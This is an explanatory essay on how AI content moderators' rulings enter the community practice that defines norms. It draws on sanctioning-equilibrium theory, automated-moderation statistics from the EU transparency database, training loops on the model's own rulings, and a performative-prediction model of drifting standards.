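# When AI rulings become part of the community practice that defines norms

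## What does it mean for a community's practice to fix what a norm means?

A norm is a shared standard that classifies conduct as acceptable or unacceptable and that a group's members enforce with sanctions. A sanction is any penalty they impose for a violation, from a word of criticism to exclusion. Dress codes, queueing conventions, website rules and much of the law are norms in this sense. The words of a rule seldom settle every case that arises under it, so philosophers, legal scholars and economists have long asked what else determines a norm's content. One answer is the community's practice of judging, punishing and tolerating conduct. That answer now matters in practice because AI systems make or draft many of those judgments, and because some researchers want AI systems to learn norms by observing how communities judge conduct.

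Suppose an online forum's written rules include "no personal attacks". During a long quarrel, a member replies to several others, "you people never learn", and one of them reports the comment. A moderator must now judge whether the comment violates the norm. This judgment is a classification, and it becomes a ruling if she acts on it by removing the comment or rejecting the report.

The rule's wording doesn't help her much. A remark to "you people" falls under the rule if "personal" means aimed at persons instead of their arguments, but not if it means aimed at a named individual. "Never learn" could be a slur on the members' intelligence or a weary observation that they have made the same mistake before. The forum's owners could write a longer rule that defines a personal attack as a derogatory remark about a member or a group of members. The moderator would then have to decide whether "never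 learn" is derogatory, and defining that word would raise the same difficulty, a regress familiar from Wittgenstein's and Kripke's work on rules. Even careful drafters may need open-ended terms. In a talk on AI alignment (*Alignment is social*, 2025), the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield observed that constitutions need terms such as "due process" if they are to survive social change. Some institution then has to settle what those terms cover.

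The intention of the rule's author looks more promising, but it shapes the norm only through the community's practice. Suppose the forum's founder wrote the rule after two members had spent a week calling each other idiots. Very likely she never considered whether it should also ban sneers at a group, like this one. She may have left since, or the rule may have been written by a committee whose members wanted different things. Even a definite intention has little effect if she never shares it, since the people who decide what to post and what to report don't know about it. Her intention does shape the norm if she is still around to answer questions and members treat her answers as authoritative and abide by them, but those answers are then already part of the forum's practice.

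A working moderator would probably look at how the forum has dealt with such comments before. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe moderators as relying partly on explicit rules and partly on common sense and knowledge of how the community handled earlier disruptions. Suppose a gardening forum and a football forum have the same written rule. On the gardening forum, moderators have removed "you people" remarks for years, regulars rebuke anyone who makes them, and appeals fail. On the football forum, such remarks stay up, and members tease whoever complains. The same comment breaks the gardening forum's norm but not the football forum's.

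Community practice is the whole pattern of rulings, sanctions, tolerance, criticism and appeal in a group over time. The practice view holds that this pattern fixes what a norm means, beyond its wording or its author's intention. This claim is stronger than saying past rulings are good evidence of that meaning. Someone who thinks a norm means what its author intended could also treat past rulings as evidence of that intention. On the practice view, past rulings help determine the meaning, and there is no separate meaning for them to be evidence of.

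### Punishment before compliance

The version of the practice view that has most influenced AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, comes from research on the origins of law. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) wanted to explain how order can exist where no state enforces it, as in medieval Iceland or California during the gold rush. They define a normative social order as an equilibrium in which people's conduct follows the community's shared evaluations of what is good and bad. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that persists because nobody does better by being the only one to depart from it. On this account, norms are a result of people's interaction, not an input to it.

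Most theories of norms start with why people comply. Hadfield and Weingast start with punishment, reasoning that people will avoid whatever others reliably punish. They mean punishment by third parties, who are members of the group other than the victim and who act on the group's shared classification of conduct rather than a private grievance. Such punishment includes mockery, criticism and refusal to cooperate. The puzzle is how ordinary people manage to punish the same things when punishing is a burden and they disagree about what deserves it.

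Hadfield and Weingast's model has two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller, who can sometimes cut costs at a buyer's expense. Each buyer has her own view of which shortcuts breach the contract, and neither the seller nor the other buyer can observe it. The buyers can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for one period, and this deters him only if both do it. Since they cannot confer, each has to guess whether the other will treat a given act as a breach. A public source of classifications removes the guesswork, provided everyone knows that everyone consults it. But a boycott also hurts the buyer, so she will join only if the public classifications condemn, often enough, the acts she herself considers breaches. Hadfield and Weingast call this condition sufficient convergence. If the public classifications differ too much from either buyer's own view, she stops taking part in boycotts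 and deterrence fails for both.

The forum has the same structure. A habitual sneerer might stop if the regulars all ignored him, but not if only one did. The regulars disagree about whether "you people never learn" deserves that response. They can act together if they all rely on the moderators' published decisions, and they will keep doing so as long as those decisions rule against enough of what each of them dislikes.

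Hadfield and Weingast call the source of the shared classifications a classification institution. They took the term from computer science, where a classifier, such as a spam filter, assigns each item one of a fixed set of labels. In the 2014 paper, the institution is an identifiable person or organisation, such as a court. Hadfield's later work extends the term to any source, formal or informal, whose classifications a group uses to coordinate its sanctions. In her 2025 talk, she includes even a conversation among colleagues about who left the milk out, because such conversations have their own rules and settle into predictable patterns.

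Hadfield and Weingast argue that an identifiable institution can coordinate punishment only if its classifications are public, clear, stable and general, it reasons impartially, and members can bring their own cases to it. Legal philosophers have praised these qualities as ideals, but Hadfield and Weingast derive them from what keeps people willing to take part in punishment. If the forum's moderators decided in secret and changed their standards every week, a regular could not predict which comments others would shun, and she would have little reason to shun any. *Normative Modules* (2024), a paper on agents built from language models, describes the underlying condition in game theory terms. The institution implements a correlated equilibrium, in which all players base their actions on a common signal, and no player gains by sanctioning according to a private classification while the others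 follow the shared one.

### The sanctioning equilibrium

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, translates this account into the mathematics that AI researchers use for learning agents. It uses a Markov game, a model in which several agents act at each step and their joint actions determine the next state of the world. Within this game, the essay defines a sanctioning equilibrium, whose parts apply to the forum as follows. The probabilities are invented, and 1 stands for a violation.

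| Symbol | Meaning | On the forum |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states | The thread so far: who is talking to whom, how heated it is, what came before |
| *A* | The possible actions | Posting a comment, replying, reporting, removing, ignoring |
| *C*: *S* × *A* → {0, 1} | The classification scheme, which labels each action in each state | Posting "you people never learn" gets 1 in an angry thread and 0 in a joking exchange between old friends |
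| *σᵢ*: *S* × *A* → Δ(*Aᵢ*) | The sanctioning scheme, which gives the probability of each response by agent *i* to a violation | A moderator removes the comment with probability 0.9; a regular rebukes its author with probability 0.3 and otherwise scrolls past |
| *π\** | The joint policy: how everyone behaves, as posters and as sanctioners | Members mostly avoid such remarks, and when someone makes one the others respond as *σ* prescribes |

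The policy *π\** is an equilibrium if no agent can improve its expected outcome by changing its own behaviour while the others carry on. Someone tempted to sneer holds back because having the remark removed and losing standing would outweigh the pleasure of making it. A regular tempted to stop rebuking people continues because her silence would suggest to others that the norm is lapsing, and she prefers the forum with the norm.

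The definition has no term for the wording of the rule "no personal attacks" or for the founder's intention. Both can influence which classification scheme the members settle on, but once they have settled, *C* is whatever scheme the members' conduct implements. The definition guarantees that the community's practice is stable, but not that it is good. A forum that tolerates sneers can be in equilibrium, and so can one that hounds newcomers for their spelling.

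A newcomer does not know which equilibrium the community is in. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell combine the unknowns into one term, *θ* = (*C*, *σ*, *π\**). In their model, the agent holds a probability distribution over *θ* and revises it as it sees what others punish. They define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours, and adjust future actions accordingly. Formally, an agent is *ε* normatively competent if, across a range of communities, it performs within *ε* of an agent that knew each community's *θ* from the start. Some gap may be unavoidable. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, even an ideal learner will be punished at least once.

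Competence alone would permit an agent to post sneers when no moderator is awake. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore add normative compliance, which they measure by counting the sanctionable acts an agent commits in excess of those under *π\**, whether or not anyone punishes them. An unacceptable comment remains unacceptable even if nobody notices it, because practice, as they understand it, includes what members would have done about the comment and what they would say if asked, as well as the punishments they actually impose.

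### Precedent instead of payoffs

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Vezhnevets and colleagues give a similar definition in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), without assuming that anyone calculates costs and benefits. They call behaviour normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent, and generic if it holds among strangers and not merely within a family or a circle of friends. They count approval as well as disapproval as a sanction, and they stress the effect of sanctions on bystanders, since everyone who reads a public rebuke learns what the forum accepts.

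Leibo and colleagues' model of the individual draws on large language models. A person acts by completing a pattern, as though answering the question of what someone like her does in a situation like this. The moderator removes the comment because the removals she remembers make removal the natural next step. Their test is to replace some fraction of an actor's memories of one response with memories of another. If the actor is convention-sensitive, its behaviour shifts, and the shift grows with the fraction replaced. If half of the moderator's remembered removals became memories of comments left standing, she would remove fewer.

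Both theories ground norms in patterns of sanctioning, and Leibo and colleagues cite Hadfield and Weingast for this. The theories differ on what sustains those patterns, and therefore on how they change. For Hadfield and Weingast, a trusted institution can announce a new rule, and members will follow it if they expect one another to. For Leibo and colleagues, a lone deviation adds one weak precedent against many contrary ones, so change requires many people to produce new precedents together. They cite experiments in which a committed minority of around 25% was enough to change the whole group's behavior. Both processes probably operate in a forum. A moderators' announcement can change what counts as a violation overnight, but members who remember years of tolerance may keep posting and excusing the old remarks for months.

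### Why have an agent read norms from practice?

A designer could instead give an AI system a written list of norms, or train it on the preferences of many individuals. The objection from incompleteness is that no list can foresee every case. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell compare an AI agent's instructions to an employment contract, which always leaves gaps. Human employees fill those gaps with outside norms and laws, which have gaps too. In one of their cases, an agent choosing suppliers for a retailer receives emails in which a salesperson disparages a racial group. The retailer's stated criteria of price, quality and reliability do not cover this. One community would expect the agent to drop the supplier, while another would consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to the purchase.

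Norms are also local and change quickly, so training data collected last year may describe norms that a forum no longer follows. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) add that norms are numerous and often arbitrary, so general moral reasoning is not enough to work them out. They also say that the people who enforce norms rarely explain which one someone has broken. A member whose comment meets with silence has to work out why.

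These arguments show why the ability to infer norms from practice would be useful, but current systems have it only in part. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed AI models in simulated cafés and shops where the other agents obeyed a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as an unusual way of queueing, and a red mark appeared on any agent that broke it. After observing for 200 steps, the models had to complete errands without a violation. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, which rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. The models learned mainly from their own penalties. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false theory of the norm while other agents made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement when told the norm suggests that stating a norm, where a community can, still works better than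 leaving the agent to infer it.

A system that reads practice must also distinguish what a group enforces from what some members happen to do. Wynn and colleagues had a newcomer join a debate in which other agents shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden style rule. The newcomer tended to copy individual agents' unenforced quirks along with the rule, even when copying used up a limited word allowance. Li and colleagues found less of this. When they gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and its success rate stayed perfect on six of eight norms. They ran that check on only one model and on norms it had already mastered, so the result shows that a strong model can tell habits from norms, but not how often models do so in general. On the forum, a system would confuse the two if it treated one moderator's dislike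 of sarcasm as a forum rule.

### Who counts as a participant?

In both experiments, the community consisted entirely of software. The background agents were scripted route planners in NormGym and copies of a small language model in the debate, but under the definition in use, what they enforced was the norm. The theory permits this. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell chose the framework partly because it assumes only that agents pursue their own interests, not that they are human. They also want AI agents to help punish violations, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. They argue that if AI agents replaced human trading partners and ignored such conduct, people would have less reason to comply.

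Now suppose that the forum's owners install an AI moderator trained on past removals, and that it removes "you people never learn". *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists moderators of organisational rules among the human roles that autonomous agents are taking over, and warns that such agents could strain and eventually break the norms people maintain. Some members who see the removal hold back similar remarks, others begin to report them, and the next moderator finds the case among the precedents. If members coordinate their sanctions on the ruling, it is part of the practice, just as a human moderator's ruling would be. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell insist that AI agents should not displace people's power to determine the norms of their communities. But (*C*, *σ*, *π\**) does not record which rulings came from people, and a system built to follow the forum's practice is now also a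 source of it.

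## How do an AI system's rulings become part of that practice?

The AI moderator's removal of "you people never learn" can influence later rulings even if no person checks it. Members who see the removal adjust to it, and the forum's software stores it as an example for the next version of the model. The human moderators may reword the rule if the model applies it oddly, and AI agents that read the forum may treat the removal as evidence of what the group accepts. The forum is imaginary, but large platforms already make a great many rulings with no person involved.

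### The scale of automated moderation

The largest public count comes from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send users a "statement of reasons" whenever they restrict content, and to file a copy in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In the 180 days to early September 2026, 367 platforms filed about 3.8 billion statements and marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That share is a poor guide to disputes between people, because the database also covers online shops, and delisted products make up much of the total.

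In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) analysed the 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their owner, Meta, described extensive automated moderation in its separate transparency reports. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible, since X usually acted on the day the content appeared. The percentages therefore depend on how each company fills in the form as well as on how it moderates. TikTok's figure, however, agrees with its own transparency report. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the company reported that automated systems acted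 on 93.8% of violating content before any person reviewed it.

Much of this automation is older than large language models, but in 2026 language models began to take over the cases that platforms used to send to people. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would keep the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. In June, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, summarised a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the plans. By their account, language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review that year, and the cut could exceed 90% for some types of content. Other outlets made broader claims. For example, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff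 with AI*, put the AI share at half of all content review. The narrower version is safer to rely on because it specifies what each percentage is a share of.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well its AI moderation systems work. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The Oversight Board says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it has begun research to guide companies that moderate with language models.

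In its March announcement, Meta also assured users that its Community Standards "aren't changing" as part of the shift. On the practice view, that assurance covers only the wording. If the new reviewers apply the same wording differently and users adapt, the norm has changed.

### What members learn from removals

Most members learn a forum's norms by watching what happens to comments. The author of a removed comment has the most information, because she receives a notice. The European Commission explains that, under EU law, this notice must give clear and specific reasons and refer to the law or the term of service that the content broke. The notice may still not tell her what in her comment broke the rule. The European Commission's database entry *Statement of reason details* (2026) concerns an item that TikTok removed in May 2026. Under facts and circumstances, TikTok stated only that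 it had acted on a report of a violation. As its explanation, it quoted its general policy against behaviour that "harasses, humiliates, threatens, or doxes anyone".

If the author of "you people never learn" received a notice like that, she would know that her comment was unacceptable but not why. The reason could have been "you people", "never learn" or the angry thread around them. The safest way for her to prevent another removal is to avoid all three, so she may come to follow a stricter norm than the one the moderator applied.

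Bystanders learn less from a removal. Only those who saw the comment before it disappeared will notice that it is gone. Nobody can use the EU database to see which remarks a platform treats as harassment because, as Trujillo and colleagues explain, its entries describe each decision without including the content or allowing anyone to trace it.

Bystanders do see everything that stays up, and they may reasonably take it as permitted. But a comment can survive because the AI moderator judged it acceptable, because the system failed to recognise a violation, or because it never examined the comment. The strength of survival as evidence depends on the system's recall, the share of all violations that it catches, while the strength of a removal depends on its precision, the share of the items it flags that really are violations. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues list a self-reported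 precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for Facebook's automated moderation. If the forum's AI moderator performed like that, a removal would be strong evidence of the norm it was applying, but survival would be weak evidence, since nearly half of all personal attacks would stay up unless a person caught them. Members who took survival as permission would infer a laxer norm than the moderator's. The figures are used here only as an illustration, and companies may not calculate them in the same way. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content, which would mean that its systems missed almost every violation.

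Members then act on what they have inferred. One regular tells a newcomer, "that sort of thing gets removed here", and another reports a similar remark. The AI moderator now serves as a classification institution for them.

### Rulings as training data

The forum's software also logs each comment and what happened to it. When the owners update the AI moderator, they can use this log for reference labels, which are past judgments used to train a classifier or score its accuracy. The comment "You people never learn" is labeled a violation, and unless the log also records who made each ruling, the model's own decision will look exactly like a human moderator's.

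Meta's situation shows why a company might come to depend on such labels. The Spanish-language technology site RedUSERS reported in *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) that Meta had switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and trained its moderation bots on past human decisions. The site pointed out that Meta will lose its supply of new human decisions as it gives up human moderation, while the content on its networks keeps changing. A company in that position can keep using old labels, pay people to make new ones, or train on the model's own rulings. Old labels may reflect a norm that users no longer follow, and training on the model's rulings means that the model helps set the standard it is supposed to learn.

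The people who remain also see an unusual selection of cases. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes human moderators as now mostly reviewing edge cases and appeals and, increasingly, labelling training data. Suppose the forum's AI moderator removes 1,000 comments in a month. Users appeal 40 of the removals, and a human moderator restores 15 comments. The log now contains 985 violations, but a person has examined only 25 of them. The other 960 count as violations because nobody appealed, whether the users agreed, didn't know how to appeal or left the forum. Every comment that stayed up may also enter the log as acceptable, even if neither a person nor the model considered it.

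*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a theoretical paper on how machine-written language re-enters human practice, argues that a modest share of machine material can transform a practice if people keep adopting it and it stays in circulation. For example, if the forum's log starts with only human rulings and new AI rulings replace a random 5% of the log each month, the fraction of the original rulings left after *n* months is 0.95ⁿ. After one year, 46% of them are gone, and after two years, 71%, though no single month would have looked like a turning point.

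That replacement does not necessarily change the norm. If the AI moderator decides each case as the human moderators would have, the log's contents stay much the same. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this reproduction, as opposed to transformation, and point out that comparing outcomes cannot detect it. The forum would need a record of where each log entry came from to know how far its norm now depends on the model. The EU database has a field for this information, so it matters that platforms fill it in so inconsistently.

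The loop can also occur without retraining. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish a computational recursion, in which machine output enters the training data of later models, from a social one, in which it changes what people say and expect. For example, forum members could learn from an AI moderator's removals even if the forum deleted its log every night.

### Rules rewritten for a model

A forum can also set up an AI moderator without any past rulings. The moderators put their written rules in the instructions (the prompt) for a general-purpose language model and ask it whether a comment breaks them. Neumann and colleagues call this method "policy-as-prompt". One of their examples is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes a written policy and a post and returns a label with an explanation. The method appeals to moderators because they can change the policy by editing a sentence,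 without retraining the model.

The model also receives instructions other than the forum's rules. Those of the company that developed the model are supposed to take priority, followed by those of businesses that build products on it, and then those of the people who use these products. If the developer has told the model to treat a certain slur as harmful wherever it appears, the model may not honour an exception written by a forum whose members use the word affectionately about themselves. Neumann and colleagues argue that a forum that seems to be writing a hard rule is really adding one instruction to a hierarchy that may conflict with it. The model may also fail to follow an instruction that has priority, for instance when a poster hides competing instructions inside a comment, a trick known as prompt injection.

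Moderators who use such a system have a reason to change the rules to fit it. Suppose the AI moderator sees each comment alone and keeps removing "you people never learn" from joking exchanges between old friends, which the forum has always allowed. The moderators could pay for a system that reads the whole thread and the members' history, or they could reword the rule as "no insulting language about other members, even in jest", which would make the removals correct. In the notation of the sanctioning equilibrium, the classification *C* used to depend on both the state *S* and the action *A*, and after the rewording it depends on the action alone. The forum would then prohibit teasing between friends because the model couldn't distinguish it from real insults, even though nobody in the forum had decided it was unacceptable.

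Neumann and colleagues expect such changes in self-governing communities. They argue that the guidelines become "what the generative AI system can operationalize" and then change as language models change. They also expect communities to lose expertise. A volunteer who applies a rule draws on her knowledge of the community and adds to it, and what she learns informs the next revision of the rules. If she stops making rulings, she learns less that can inform those revisions. On centrally run platforms, where policy specialists traditionally tested drafts with moderators and outside experts, the specialists would increasingly write for a machine instead.

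Neumann and colleagues argue for these effects but did not measure them. They did not follow any community before and after it adopted an AI moderator, or count how many rules moderators reworded. AI moderation could also have the opposite effects. A rule explicit enough for a model may be easier for a newcomer to follow, and Hadfield and Weingast list clarity as one of the qualities that let people coordinate their sanctions. If the AI moderator handled the spam, volunteers might have more time for the hard cases, from which they probably learn the most.

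The argument is stronger where the prompt is secret. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may not want to publish their prompts for fear of helping people evade them. Members would then read one text while the model applied another. Coordination requires public classifications, and these would no longer be fully public. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how each prompt affects the model's judgments, and using models only to assist or supplement human decisions. A separate problem is whether a person who approves an AI draft is really deciding.

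### Agents that learn from visible rulings

AI agents, as well as people, now join online communities. Wynn and colleagues mention agents that browse discussion boards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn from other agents' solutions. To take part in such a community, an agent has to work out the community's norms from what it can see, which may include an AI moderator's rulings. Wynn and colleagues' debate experiment tests how well agents can do this.

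The newcomer in the experiment was a small language model, Gemma-3 4B, and the established community was two agents running GPT-5-nano. They debated difficult questions from a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, and the two agents replied "No response." whenever the newcomer's message broke their hidden norm. Learning the norm benefited the newcomer, because access to the others' reasoning made its answers more accurate. Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary norms, so that no model could know them from its training. One required messages of more than 400 words, and another required the made-up word "brimble" in place of "because".

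When the newcomer had a record of the last ten debates but no component dedicated to norms, its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Even Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, mostly failed to follow the norms in this setup. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", which rewrote the newcomer's draft to fit what the community seemed to require. The simplest of several designs edited the draft to resemble accepted messages, while another compared accepted messages with refused ones to find the difference. The modules improved compliance considerably, but the results varied widely with the type of norm and the model that powered the module.

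The modules that followed the true norm best also tended to copy the most unenforced habits from individual agents. In one run, the norm was to include a particular symbol. In its written summary of the norm, the module also listed a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements, and gave each a purpose, such as marking secondary points in a list. Modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat less. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside for them, but the modules kept copying even when messages were limited to 200 words and the habits included writing a sonnet before answering. In that test, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half with the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B.

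On the forum, an agent might learn from the AI moderator's removals to avoid sneering at groups. It might also notice that the moderator thanks everyone and writes in bullet points, and conclude that the forum requires this too. If it starts doing the same, a second agent would see two participants with the same habits, which makes the habits look more like norms.

Wynn and colleagues did not test such a chain. In their experiment, a single newcomer in a stable community learned from its peers and their refusals, and no moderator issued public rulings. The copying may also be a weakness of the models they used, since GPT-5.6 Sol avoided it in Li and colleagues' narrower check. The chain is therefore a plausible risk in communities with many weak agents, but less likely where agents are strong.

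### When does a machine-made pattern become a norm?

A pattern in an AI system's rulings is not automatically a norm. Suppose the forum's AI moderator removes every comment that contains "you people", including "you people have been so kind to me". Members might regard this as just a faulty filter. Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three markers that distinguish a norm from a mere regularity: correction, expectation and codification. They developed these markers for wording. In their main illustration, teachers adopt a language model's phrasing for assessment criteria, come to expect it from one another, and write it into their marking rubrics. The markers can also be applied to a moderator's rulings.

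Correction means that others treat a departure from the pattern as an error and try to fix it. On the forum, regulars would tell the grateful newcomer to say "you all" next time. Liapis and Panagopoulos count automated checks as correction, so the AI moderator's own removals would satisfy this marker from the first day. Correction by members is therefore more informative when a machine enforces the pattern.

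Expectation means that members expect one another to avoid the phrase and believe others expect the same of them. A member who used it would feel obliged to add that she meant it kindly. This marker is absent if members think the ban is silly and write "y0u people" to get round it.

Codification happens when the pattern enters a text that later participants must follow, such as the forum's pinned guide, the training material for new volunteers or the AI moderator's prompt. Whoever edits these texts therefore has great influence. One moderator who adds "you people" to the pinned guide may do more to preserve the ban than a hundred members who quietly stop using the phrase.

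None of the markers requires members to know that a machine started the pattern. For example, two years later a regular may sincerely say that "you people" has always been rude in that community.

This test is stricter than the sanctioning equilibrium, in which the AI moderator is one more agent that sanctions. Liapis and Panagopoulos hold that machine output has no normative authority of its own and gains normative force only when people and institutions take it up. An outage could show whether the forum's members have made the norm their own. If the AI moderator went offline for a month and members kept rebuking anyone who wrote "you people", they would have done so. If the phrase came straight back, its absence had depended on the moderator.

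Even a pattern with all three markers may not have been caused by the AI system. The phrase "you people", for example, may have been going out of fashion anyway. According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, a system's output changes a practice only if people adopt it (uptake) and what they adopt stays in circulation (persistence). The size of the change is the difference between the actual practice and a counterfactual baseline, the practice as it would have been without the system.

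One way to estimate the baseline is to compare the forum with a similar one that has no AI moderator. Suppose both forums began with 40 friendly uses of "you people" per 10,000 comments, and a year later the rate is 10 on the forum with the AI moderator and 25 on the other. If the two would otherwise have followed the same trend, 15 of the 30 uses lost on the moderated forum would have disappeared anyway, and the AI moderator accounts for the other 15. The count has to include comments the AI moderator removed, because otherwise members would seem to be using the phrase less than they are.

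Liapis and Panagopoulos found no systematic evidence on any of the three markers for machine-written language. Researchers have mostly documented the uptake of single words. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite one estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Uptake can reverse once people recognise its source. After "delve" became known as a word ChatGPT uses often, its frequency in scientific abstracts fell sharply, apparently because authors had begun to edit it out. Forum members who discovered that a filter had started the ban on "you people" might likewise begin to use the phrase on purpose.

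## Can the standard move while the system's measured accuracy improves?

The standard can move while measured accuracy improves, because accuracy is measured as agreement with reference labels, and both the labels and the people who supply them may have moved towards the system. Suppose the forum's owners retrain the AI moderator every month, compare its rulings with the latest log, and see the score rise each time. The score could be rising because the moderator is learning the members' norm or because the members are adopting the moderator's. An invented model with two moving lines shows how both can happen at once.

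### Two lines that meet

Give every comment a civility score from 0 (open abuse) to 1 (plain kindness). Members regard a comment as a violation if it scores below their line, *h*, and the AI moderator removes it if it scores below the classifier's line, *m*. At the start, *h* = 0.50 and *m* = 0.70, so the AI moderator is too strict. For example, it removes the old friends' joking "you people never learn", which scores 0.60. Each round of retraining then changes both lines:

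- *m* becomes (1 − *w*)*h* + *wm*, where *w* is the share of training labels that are the classifier's own unreviewed rulings.
- *h* becomes (1 − *a*)*h* + *am*, where *a* is how far members adjust to enforcement.

Let *w* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.2. This *w* is not extreme, since people examined under 3% of the violations in the forum's monthly log.

In each round, the members' line rises by *a* times the gap between the lines, and the classifier's line falls by (1 − *w*) times the gap. The gap is therefore multiplied by *w* − *a*, or 0.7, each round. The members move twice as far as the classifier, so they cover two thirds of the original distance. The lines meet at ((1 − *w*)*h* + *am*) / ((1 − *w*) + *a*), using the starting values of *h* and *m*, which here gives (0.05 + 0.14) / 0.3, or 0.633.

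If comments spread evenly over the scale, the share on which two lines disagree equals the distance between them, which gives these scores for the AI moderator:

| Round | *h* | *m* | Agreement with the log | Agreement with members today | Agreement with members' original line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 98.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.680 | 98.6% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.656 | 99.3% | 93.1% | 84.4% |
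| 10 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 86.5% |
| Limit | 0.633 | 0.633 | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

Agreement with the log is high from the start because nine tenths of the log's labels are the AI moderator's own rulings. Recommender systems have a similar problem, since users can respond only to what the system recommends. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that adding those responses to the test data reinforces bias in the evaluation.

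The AI moderator's agreement with the members becomes nearly perfect, although the members' line has moved two thirds of the way to the moderator's mistaken one. From round four, the friends' joke is a violation by the members' own standard. The last column also improves, because the AI moderator learned something from people. Owners who tested every version on a file of old human rulings would see the score rise steadily and then stall at 87%. Meanwhile, the members' agreement with their own earlier judgments falls from 100% to 87%, which none of the three scores measures.

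If members ignore enforcement (*a* = 0), their line stays at 0.50 and the classifier's falls to meet it. Rising accuracy then reflects the classifier moving toward the members' standard, as the owners hope. If the log contains only the classifier's rulings (*w* = 1), its line stays at 0.70 and the members' line rises to meet it. The owners can calculate *w* if the log records who made each ruling. To estimate *a*, they would have to track members' judgments over time, because experiments on how far an AI suggestion moves a human judge are only a partial guide.

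### Stable is not the same as best

The theory of such loops in machine learning is called performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution, which Perdomo and colleagues replace with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results from using the model with parameters *θ*.

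A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss, or average error, on the data that the first model's use produces. In symbols, *θ*\* is stable if it minimises the expected value of the loss *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over all *θ*, with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*\*). Retraining a stable model on this data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, *γ* is how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* is how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. If the data respond too strongly to the model, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between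 0 and 1 for ever.

For squared error, *γ*/*β* is 1. Given enough time, the forum's members adopt the classifier's line completely, so the sensitivity is exactly 1 and the condition narrowly fails. Any point where the two lines coincide is then stable, and the starting values determine which one the forum reaches. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never provide evidence against the model.

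A stable model may not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is 1/2 + *μX* + *εθX*, where *X* is either 1 or −1 and the model predicts 1/2 + *θX*. The stable model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*), but the model with the lowest loss has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2 and *X* is 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, which is the true chance. The lowest-loss model predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%, yet its average squared error is smaller (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

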